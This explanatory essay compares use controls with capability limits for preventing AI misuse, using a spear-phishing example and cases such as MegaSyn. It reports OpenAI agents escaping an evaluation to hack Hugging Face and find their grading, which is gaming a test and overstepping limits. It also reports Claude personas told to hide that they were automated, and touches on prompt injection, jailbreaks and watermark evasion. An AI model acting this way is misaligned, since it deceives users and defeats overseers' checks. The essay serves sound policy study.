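# Preventing AI misuse: controlling how AI is used versus limiting what models can do

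## What the two approaches are and where each one acts

AI misuse is the intentional use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, as defined in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The definition excludes accidents and incompetent use. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that what counts as harmful depends on people's values, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. That is easy to judge for fraud but much harder for political manipulation. Much of the concern is about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text of their own. Fraudsters use them to write scam messages, and governments and political groups use them to write propaganda.

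Most people in the field would use more than one kind of protection, but they disagree about where the main effort should go. One approach leaves the model's abilities alone and governs how people use them through application-layer controls: the instructions a model receives, the data and tools it can reach, filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on users and monitoring of accounts. Its supporters usually add downstream defences, which sit outside any AI system at the point where harm reaches a victim, such as a mail filter or a bank's payment check. The other approach limits capability, either by ensuring the model can't do the harmful thing at all or by keeping a model that can do it off general release.

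Two companies may be in a position to stop a user from causing harm with a model. The provider makes or hosts the model, and the deployer builds it into a product. Sometimes one firm does both.

### One email, from training data to bank transfer

Spear phishing is sending a fraudulent message that is tailored to one recipient and made to look as if it comes from someone they trust. For example, a bookkeeper at a small building firm might get an email that appears to be from a timber supplier. It mentions the trade fair she posted photographs of last week and asks her to send this month's payment to a new account.

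Models write such emails well. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers had five models produce 17,916 of them from public social media data and scored each email on eight yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4, already an old model by then, passed on persuasiveness more than 98% of the time. Google's Gemma, which anyone can download, passed 96.3% of the time on persuasiveness but only 59.4% on credibility. (These are scores for the text. They don't count people fooled.)

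A provider's first chance to prevent the bookkeeper's email comes before the model exists, when it can filter harmful material out of the training data. It is hard to say what the provider would remove in this case, since a request to update bank details reads much like thousands of honest ones. Filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Phishing looks like a narrow behaviour that uses ordinary letter-writing skills.

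After the model is trained, the provider can train it further to decline certain requests (refusal training), which hides an ability without removing it, or try to make the model unlearn the ability altogether. This difference matters most once outsiders have a copy of the model. The provider then decides how to release the model. It can publish the model's files, offer the model only through its own servers, or restrict access to customers whose identity or purpose it has checked (gated access).

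A deployer now puts the model into a product, such as a writing assistant, and gives it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt might forbid writing in the name of a real company. A system prompt is a weak barrier on its own. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that users can easily get round system prompts by prompt injection, which means slipping conflicting instructions into the text the model reads.

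The email also needs facts about the bookkeeper, which the fraudster can paste in or have software collect. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) presents a tool that scraped each target's digital footprint, then wrote and sent a personalised email. It was tested on 101 people recruited for the study. A deployer can stop its product from looking up private individuals. The building firm can also make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues suggest for this kind of attack in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024).

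Once the model has written the email, an output filter can check it before the user sees it. The filter is usually a second, smaller model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. It has only the text of the email, which doesn't show who owns the new bank account. Account monitoring uses more evidence because it covers many requests from the same user. A user who requests apologies in the names of forty different suppliers is worth investigating, even though a single apology from a timber supplier would mean little. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* lists the usual responses as a warning, a temporary cut in access, or a ban.

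Once the email leaves the AI system, the firm's mail filter may detect that the sender's address nearly matches one in the bookkeeper's contacts. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, such a filter can work without determining whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If the email gets through and she believes it, the bank can make the last check by comparing the supplier's name with the name on the account, or by holding a first payment to an unfamiliar account.

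All this assumes that the fraudster uses a model on someone else's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the provider has no account to monitor, and Clifford observes that a user can often switch off the model's filters and system prompts by changing a few lines of code. That leaves only the measures the provider took before release and those the firm, the mail service and the bank take afterwards.

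### The Misuse Chain, and why authors sort the same measures differently

Anderljung and Hazell arrange such steps into a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. A person first needs the means to carry out the misuse, the misuse then causes harm, and finally others react. Each stage has its own kind of intervention.

Interventions at the *modify capabilities* stage change which abilities exist and who can access them. Making a toxin takes chemicals as well as a design, and a propagandist needs social media accounts that look real, so this stage includes controls on things beyond AI, such as chemicals and accounts. It also includes measures that don't prevent misuse by themselves but help later, such as a hidden watermark that lets a platform recognise a model's output.

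*Mitigating harm* means stopping misuse from spreading, or weakening its effect, after it has happened. Measures include screening mail and depriving attackers of information. The paper's example of the latter is Twitter's decision to charge for automated access to its data, which the company claimed was partly to shut out bots.

*Respond to harm.* Courts punish offenders, and legislators change the rules. In 2019 a student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until he admitted it. The US government's comment portal later added tests to keep bots out. Liability rules also belong to this stage. American law limits how much cardholders can lose to fraud, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

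Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the two later stages, because a mail service or a court has more facts about a case than the model's maker. They would restrict capabilities where the harm is large, later defences are weak, or a well-targeted measure exists. They weigh the misuse a measure prevents against the honest use it hinders.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions on capabilities will be increasingly warranted, but they mean more than weaker models. Their category "modify capabilities" also includes output filters, checks on users and the logging of suspicious requests, because the capability in question is the person's. A fraudster whose account the provider has closed has lost a capability, even though the model is as able as before. The paper's conclusion therefore doesn't quite settle the dispute between controlling use and limiting models.

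Siddiqui and colleagues also use the word broadly, but for a different reason. By "capability control" they mean hard limits on what a system may do, whatever the context, and they sort the methods by whether engineers apply them to the training data, the model's learning, or the finished system. They therefore count guardrails and system prompts as "system-based" capability control, though they grant that such measures only suppress an ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the system around it. They class refusal training as a model-level measure and access restrictions as a system-level one. They also call unlearning "capability suppression", whereas Siddiqui and colleagues would class it as an attempt at removal.

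Researchers draw the boundaries differently, even when they work together. Bernardi and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, split the chain into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and further impact. Measures at the first two steps modify capabilities, while those at the last three are "adaptation", which changes society to deal with the AI that is available. Punishment, which came last in the Misuse Chain, moves to an earlier step called avoidance, because the threat of prison deters people before they commit a crime.

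The dispute is about whether the ability stays in the model and whether the model stays generally available. The last column of the table sorts the measures on that basis.

| Measure | Anderljung and Hazell | Bernardi and colleagues | Siddiqui and colleagues | By the test above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Data-based control | Capability limit |
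| Refusal training | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Learning-based control | Borderline |
| Gated access | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Not covered | Borderline |
| System prompt | Not covered | Not covered | System-based control | Application-layer control |
| Input and output filters | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | System-based control | Application-layer control |
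| Account monitoring and bans | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying | Not covered | Application-layer control |
| Hiding staff contact details | Mitigate harm | Adaptation (avoidance) | Not covered | Downstream defence |
| Mail filter | Mitigate harm | Adaptation (defence) | Not covered | Downstream defence |

Refusal training is borderline because the provider builds it into the model, like a capability limit, but the model still has the underlying ability. For most purposes, it is closer to a filter on use than to filtered training data. Gated access can be either type of measure. If a provider keeps a whole model from the public, as Anthropic does with its Mythos 5, that is a capability limit, because the effect on an ordinary fraudster is the same as if the model didn't exist. If the provider sells the model to the public but checks identities before unlocking one function, that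 is closer to a control on use.

### Who is misusing the model

Every control has an operator, and a control is worth little when its operator is the fraudster.

The bookkeeper's case is the familiar one, in which the misuser is an end user and both companies are honest. Someone other than the misuser then runs every control along the route. Shah and colleagues assume this when they define misuse as a user giving harmful instructions against the developer's intent. Their definition excludes a provider misusing its own model, which Anderljung and Hazell's definition covers.

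Deployers can also misuse AI themselves. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported a bot on the messaging service Telegram that gave romance scammers access to several AI models and had over 10,000 users a month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case, in which an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude talked with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep messaging. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three personas, to handle video calls and avoid suspicion.

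Here the end users were the victims and the system prompt was part of the fraud. It told the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photographs or calls. According to Anthropic, it read like an ordinary role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible inside any single exchange. The model stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that the company sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. A rule that deployers must write responsible system prompts would have done nothing, and a filter on single messages would have had little to catch. The provider's account-level investigation found the operation, and the provider closed the accounts. By then the personas had sent some 2.36 million messages. (Anthropic chose the case as a notable one, so it tells us that deployer fraud can be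 large, and nothing about how common it is.)

The provider itself could also misuse the model. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations. Advertising isn't misuse, but training a model to steer users covertly towards whoever paid would be. A provider that did this would also choose the training data, write the refusals, run the filters and keep the logs, so neither approach helps if it depends on the provider's good will. Protection would have to come from outside, from regulators, auditors or the victim's bank. Open-weight models create a milder version of the same problem, because anyone who downloads one hosts it and operates every control that runs alongside it.

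### Fraud, persuasion and manipulation

Fraud is deceiving someone to get money or something else of value, as when a criminal clones a customer's voice to authorise a payment.

Persuasion is a much wider category. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses the term for any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Within persuasion, it distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. The email to the bookkeeper is therefore persuasion that manipulates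 by deceiving her about the sender, and it is also fraud because it takes the firm's money.

Other messages are harder to classify. The distinction goes back to an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which acknowledges that it is "hard to sustain in practice" because many conversations contain both kinds of influence. For example, a charity appeal may give accurate figures and also open with a photograph chosen to make the reader cry. Anyone who wants to block manipulation, whether by using a filter or by weakening the model, has to decide how to handle such mixed messages.

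Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Any attempt to manipulate someone does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to decide. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the target worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. It bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues would count a failed attempt to manipulate someone over a trivial purchase as process harm, but the Act probably wouldn't ban it.

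Their experiments, with 10,101 participants, measured process by how often the model used manipulative cues, and outcome by how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They called the outcome "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest arguments and manipulative cues could both have contributed. The same caution applies to most research on AI persuasion, which reports average movement in percentage points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale, because a ten-point shift may come from good evidence, a trick, or both.

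## The case for controlling how AI is used

Much of the debate over whether to control how AI is used or limit what models can do responds to a short essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that, with a few exceptions, work on the model alone can't prevent misuse, because whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

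### A phishing email is an ordinary email

Their main example resembles the email to the bookkeeper. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. As text, a phishing email is a regular email. It might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's current project and ask her to open an attachment.
2. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link.
3. A fraudster can ask a model for the text without showing it the attachment or the page.
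4. The model then has the same information whether the request comes from a fraudster or from a marketing department, so it can refuse phishing emails only by refusing emails.
5. Refusing emails would block far too much honest work.

So the main defence belongs somewhere else, at a point where someone can inspect the link or the attachment. None of this depends on jailbreaks, the trick prompts that get a model to do what its refusal training forbids. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix those, but a model with flawless refusal training would still write the email. (The bookkeeper's email didn't even have a link, only a new bank account.)

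The first step of the argument isn't true of every phishing email. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reproduces a jailbreak in which the user invents a Ticketmaster employee called Bob, who offers Alice concert tickets if she emails him her credit card details. Honest companies don't ask for card details by email, so a model has good grounds to refuse to write that message. But if the fraudster asks for the same email with a link instead of the request for card details, the model no longer has those grounds. The argument therefore holds for fraudsters who take a little care, though refusals may still stop the others.

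Disinformation is even harder for a model to prevent. Even if a model never wrote a false sentence, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading information on social media had fifty times the effect of false information. If that ratio is even roughly right, a perfectly truthful model would leave most of the problem unsolved.

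Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they think it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. They put verbatim copyrighted text in the same category. They also initially included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. Many developers train their models to do that, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the tradeoff worthwhile, because people lose much less when a model refuses to draw any nudes than when it refuses to write any emails.

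They made this correction in a footnote, but it changes the argument from one about what is impossible into one about costs. Take any kind of output where the model can't tell honest requests from malicious ones. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are malicious, $H$ the average harm a malicious request leads to, $B$ the benefit of serving an honest one, and $q$ the chance that a refusal prevents the harm instead of sending the person to another tool. Refusing the whole category is worthwhile only if

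$$p\,q\,H > (1-p)\,B$$

Refusing a type of request is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the good it denies honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put it this way, but their conclusions fit this test. Suppose one email request in 10,000 came from a fraudster and every refusal prevented the harm. For refusing all of them to break even, the average malicious request would have to do 9,999 times as much harm as the average honest one does good. A single large theft might do that much harm, but the average scam email probably doesn't, since most of them fail. Refusing is also unlikely to prevent the scam, because a fraudster can write the email himself. For intimate images, honest requests do less good and the share of malicious requests is presumably larger. For a weapon that could kill millions, the potential harm might justify refusing even if only a minute share of requests were malicious.

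### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend instead

The first of their four recommendations is to put the main defences at what they call attack surfaces, the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of dangerous web addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve. The second is to judge a model by its marginal risk. In 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

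The other two concern red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think it pointless to ask red teams whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They want red teams to build the best attack they can, such as software that scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account and hides the traces, so that defenders get early warning. They want outsiders to do this because a developer has a reason not to find out whether such an attack works. If it did, the developer would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model with that use.

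Under this plan, model providers still have one important job, monitoring accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than having a model judge each request as it arrives, partly because a disinformation campaign that has already appeared on social media can serve as evidence of intent. They accept that monitoring may give closed models a safety advantage over open-weight ones.

### How the argument has developed since 2024

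Narayanan and Kapoor extend the phishing example to a whole attack in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The attacker scans profiles, picks targets, writes messages and exploits the stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious and that the harm comes from how the attacker combines them, which is visible only in the attacker's own code.

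Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving the model more context, such as a user's search history, even though this might help it judge intent. Doing so would break the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have access only to what its task requires, and would create a store of personal data for attackers to steal.

Agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) weaken this part of the argument. A fraudster who tells a single agent to find the bookkeeper, write to her and collect the money has put the whole scheme into the model's input, and a well-trained model can refuse it. He can split the job among several accounts or models, but that takes effort. Still, the dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated got a similar scheme past the model at scale.

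The 2025 essay also contrasts two broad strategies, resilience and nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor include under it licences for developers, bans on open-weight models and techniques for removing dual-use abilities from models. They expect nonproliferation to need ever harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper. They also think it is brittle. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as worms once spread through Windows computers worldwide. And if a restricted model leaks, a society that neglected its other defences has little protection.

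Supporters of use controls add that defenders need capable models too. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues this for cybersecurity on the grounds that defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and can check it before release. He wants the strongest abilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring. He also says that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years without revolutionising their operations, though he offers no figures. His view that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where the provider can watch and block them, is hard to reconcile with the dating-app case. Rescorla is less hopeful and thinks AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time.

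By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agree that slow adoption by organisations is no reason to worry less about misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for it. They also accept that holding a model back can give defenders time to prepare, but they put that time at a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, seem to have reached a similar view. In *Open-Weight Model Advances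 Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning they issued in June to mean that they no longer believe offensive cyber abilities can be kept to benign users.

The same reply cites encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. If the government had succeeded in limiting encryption, people would have been more exposed to fraud. It is a good example, although encryption is mainly a defensive tool and language models aren't.

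Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and perhaps their most awkward admission is that they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies takes only an executive order. A supporter of restrictions could fairly answer that a second-best policy is preferable if the government won't carry out the better one.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view more substantially after an incident in summer 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. This was a loss of control, not misuse, but it showed what such agents can do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions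 and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now call cyberoffence an urgent risk, but their remedy is still to build defences against each specific danger. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* as a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is one part and resilience should be central.

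### Makers of general-purpose tools

Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard reach a similar conclusion by considering the people who build models. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024), Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses fake product reviews as an example. He doesn't see how a model could distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. He therefore praises the US Federal Trade Commission for banning fake reviews and leaving model makers alone. He also supports the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to penalise people who create or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent, because it would apply whether the perpetrator used an image model or drew the picture in Microsoft Paint.

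In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that restricting access to AI models would concentrate power. He was responding to a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device is harmless, whether it is a pen, a computer or a model. He also compares models to web browsers, calculators and word processors in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Regulators who insisted on a guarantee would have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service built on top of it. The few companies with full access would then gain a great advantage, and everyone who wants power would have a reason to join them, steal from them or train a model of their own. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, secure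 sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to them.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who certifies a model before release would have to foresee every task, tool and setting it will encounter, including tools that don't exist yet. The article proposes evaluating models continuously in real use instead.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that limiting models can guarantee safety, but much less convincing against the claim that it can reduce risk. Governments require cars to have brakes even though brakes can't prevent every death. Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That may be true while the model stays on its maker's servers, but once the files are published, as Rescorla points out, nobody can take them back. Supporters of controlling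 use conclude from this that restrictions on models won't hold for long, while supporters of limiting models conclude that the decision before release is the only one that matters.

Regulating use is not necessarily the lighter option either. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warns that rules based on use are often far broader than rules based on models. A rule about uses could reach every hospital, lender and school that adopts AI, while a rule about the most capable models affects a handful of developers.

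### Reducing a hazard without reducing harm

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, about how governments manage AI risk, distinguishes hazards (the possibility of future harm) from harms (negative effects that have happened). It argues that total harm may not fall even if each company reduces the hazards in its own component, because harm comes from how components, people and institutions interact.

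The essay uses the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The recovery effort treated the broken levee as the hazard and produced a flood control system that cost $14.5 billion. But hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and a new levee doesn't fix those problems. The essay argues that safety cases make the same mistake when they are based on a model lacking some dangerous ability. They start with a supposed hazard and look for ways it might lead to harm, whereas the essay proposes starting with the harm and working backwards.

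It recommends that policymakers map everything that contributes to a given harm before choosing where to act. Deployers should assess the risks of their own use cases and leave wider systemic risks to others. Companies should bring in outside experts, and governments and companies should pay for shared research and infrastructure.

This is sound advice for phishing. A model that refuses to write the bookkeeper's email removes a hazard, but the firm still loses its money if the fraudster uses another model. But the reasoning applies equally to downstream defences. A mail filter is also one component, and a fraudster whose emails are blocked can telephone. So the essay gives a good reason to look at the whole chain, but no particular reason to expect the best place to act to be outside the model. It describes many criticisms of model-centred governance as compelling but says it doesn't aim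 to settle that debate.

### Where the output is the harm, or one success is enough

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI policy and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts that many safety measures belong in the system around the model or the setting where people use it, but holds that others make sense in the model itself. He adds that finding the right place takes skill and that "blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful".

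Narayanan and Kapoor listed exceptions to their claim and said that aligning models was useful. The number of exceptions is still in dispute. Their own correction about intimate images suggests there could be quite a few, because any category of output qualifies if it does great harm and few people want it for legitimate reasons.

Some outputs cause harm as soon as they are created. No later check can undo the creation of a sexual image of a child, whereas a bank can still stop a fraudulent payment after a bookkeeper has believed a scam email. With a deepfake of an adult, a platform can limit how far the image spreads and a court can punish whoever made it, but by then the victim has already suffered. A refusal by the model comes early enough to prevent the harm, although, as Ng observes, users often get around refusals.

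A mail filter that misses one scam in a hundred is still a good filter, because each loss is limited and the defender can learn from it. Catastrophic misuse is different, because a single engineered pandemic might leave no chance to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They say a developer would have to block all bioengineering to be sure its model couldn't help. But no safeguard is certain to work, including the checks on materials that they favour. A developer might instead withhold a small body of specialised knowledge and leave the rest of biology alone. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* starts from the intuition that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses. That kind of safety would be a property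 of the model. The same approach wouldn't work for fraud, because, as the bookkeeper's email showed, there is no comparable body of knowledge to withhold.

Some supporters of regulating use make room for such cases. In AI-Radar's summary, the IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* offers a template that sorts deployments by risk and scales duties to match, beginning with transparency for general consumer chat. The article still calls for a separate tier for dual-use hazards. Siddiqui and colleagues reach a position close to O'Keefe's on technical grounds. They would combine controls at every level because each kind fails when used alone.

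### What defences elsewhere cost

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". To take one of dozens of adaptations, everybody has to learn new ways of judging whether a video is authentic, because anyone can now generate a realistic one. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of this burden, since they collect the profits, but see no legal way to make them.

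A downstream defence also has to reach every possible victim, whereas a provider can build a refusal once for all its users. The building firm needs a good mail filter, training for its bookkeeper and a rule that someone telephones the supplier before changing any bank details. Large companies can afford these measures more easily than small ones. O'Keefe argued in a later post, which his newsletter lists under May 2024, that wide access to technologies which favour defenders can still increase risk. This might happen with fraud if banks use AI to spot scams while small firms do nothing new, because fraudsters can then concentrate on the small firms.

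AI also weakens some existing defences. People could once spot fake reviews by their similar wording, but Ng notes that automatic rewriting has made them harder to detect. Rescorla believes that much of the malicious content AI produces can't be reliably detected. He would put some effort into countering disinformation by proving where legitimate content came from, which means more work for honest publishers.

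In October 2026, many critical software flaws became public at once, in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency responders were under strain and thinks this "seems like the system working". He may be right about the companies that have such responders, but Kapoor and Narayanan count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places still under-defended.

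## The case for limiting what models can do, for good or for a time

Schools, hospitals and power grids can't rebuild their defences in a few months, and some attacks would do too much damage for anyone to learn from them. People who want to limit what models can do usually have such attacks in mind. Some would keep dangerous abilities from terrorists for as long as they can, while others would withhold those abilities only until defenders have had time to prepare.

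### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Anderljung and Hazell make a cautious case for limiting capabilities. They generally prefer measures at later stages, when people know more about each situation, but they note that societies restrict some capabilities in advance. For example, manufacturers program drones to stop at the edge of forbidden areas, and an international treaty bans chemical weapons and restricts many of their ingredients.

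Their first condition for such a restriction is that measures at later stages don't work well enough. Nuclear weapons are hard to defend against, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so governments try to limit who can get them.

The second condition is that the potential harm is large. It may be large compared with the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes from photographs. Restricting such a tool is justified even if the restriction makes it useless. The harm may also be large in absolute terms, even if the benefits are larger. Software that finds new medicines probably does more good than harm, but if it could also design a chemical weapon, it is worth spending a lot on a precise way to block that one use.

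Finally, the restriction should leave honest users mostly alone, a condition that Anderljung and Hazell also express as a formula. Many of the measures that best meet this condition make misuse easier to detect or trace, so that someone else can act on it later, and don't block anything themselves. Some work better if the provider keeps the details secret, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when their locations are secret.

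In their abstract, Anderljung and Hazell join the three conditions with "and", which suggests that a restriction must meet all of them. In the body, each condition only makes a restriction more likely to be justified. The second reading fits their examples better, because they support some early measures against phishing even though they suspect the most effective defences come later.

### Toxins and phishing emails

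In 2021, two researchers experimented with MegaSyn, a program that designs potential medicines. It normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. The researchers reversed this by swapping a 1 and a 0 in the code, then ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

This case meets the conditions well. A poisoner could strike almost anywhere, so defenders can't protect every target. The harm could be severe, and punishment comes too late for the victims. A targeted restriction also seems possible, because few honest users need a list of extremely poisonous molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering drug-discovery models only through the provider's servers, with a filter that withholds any compound above a certain toxicity. Researchers who work on antidotes could apply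 for an exemption. The provider would also log each user's requests, which could help the police stop an attack while it was still being planned.

A determined poisoner could still build a similar model, since MegaSyn's makers used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but argue that reducing the number of people who can do harm is worthwhile, even if some still can. They also think that measures outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more. Even in the case that best fits their conditions, they recommend restricting access to the model and adding a filter while leaving its ability intact.

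Phishing fits the conditions less well. The harm can be large, since many serious network intrusions begin with a spear-phishing email. But later defences work fairly well against at least some unwanted mail. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. Developers also have no targeted way to remove the ability, because the model can't distinguish a scam from a marketing email. Even if a provider trained a model not to write scam emails, a motivated fraudster with access to the model's files could undo this with further training.

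Logging and traceability are much better options. Most honest customers would notice nothing if a provider stored suspicious requests and monitored accounts, although the provider would hold more data about them. If the bookkeeper's firm lost money, the police could get a warrant and ask the provider which account had produced the email.

For that to work, the provider has to recognise its own model's text. It can watermark the text by making the model slightly favour certain words, which creates a pattern that a detector can find but a human reader can't. The detector needs a fairly long passage, but an email asking for payment to a new account may be only a few sentences. A fraudster can also have another model paraphrase the text, which may remove the pattern. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers share the detector so that each can spot customers who use its model to paraphrase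 watermarked text. Alternatively, the provider can keep a copy of everything the model writes and search it, but this takes a lot of computing power, threatens privacy and sometimes produces false matches.

Detecting AI text without such help was much harder when the paper was written. A classifier that OpenAI published in 2023 flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, so a flag only about tripled the odds that a machine had written the passage. Even a perfect detector would help less today, because so many honest businesses use AI to write their emails.

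Logging doesn't change what a model can do, but it depends on a kind of capability limit, because the provider can log requests only if it keeps the model's files private.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go much further and defend nonproliferation, the strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They argue that governments should treat the spread of dangerous AI much as they treat the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

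Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about terrorists and small pariah states. Large states can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but terrorists are less predictable, so they want to limit what terrorists can do. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group with step-by-step help from an AI model might do far more harm.

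The argument depends on whether a technology favours attackers or defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technology that favours defenders spread widely, and would restrict technology that favours attackers if the results could be catastrophic. They put biological weapons in the restricted group because a virus can copy itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. Attacks on power and water systems belong there too, because operators often leave old software unpatched for years or decades. Some can't interrupt the service to install a fix, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists. A browser like Chrome is easier to defend because it gets frequent updates.

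They propose controls at three points:

- **Chips.** Training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad.
- **Weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies would guard them against well-funded terrorists and against employees who believed everyone should have them. Governments would agree never to allow the public release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
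- **Safeguards.** Providers would combine refusal training, filters and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. They would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous new account couldn't.

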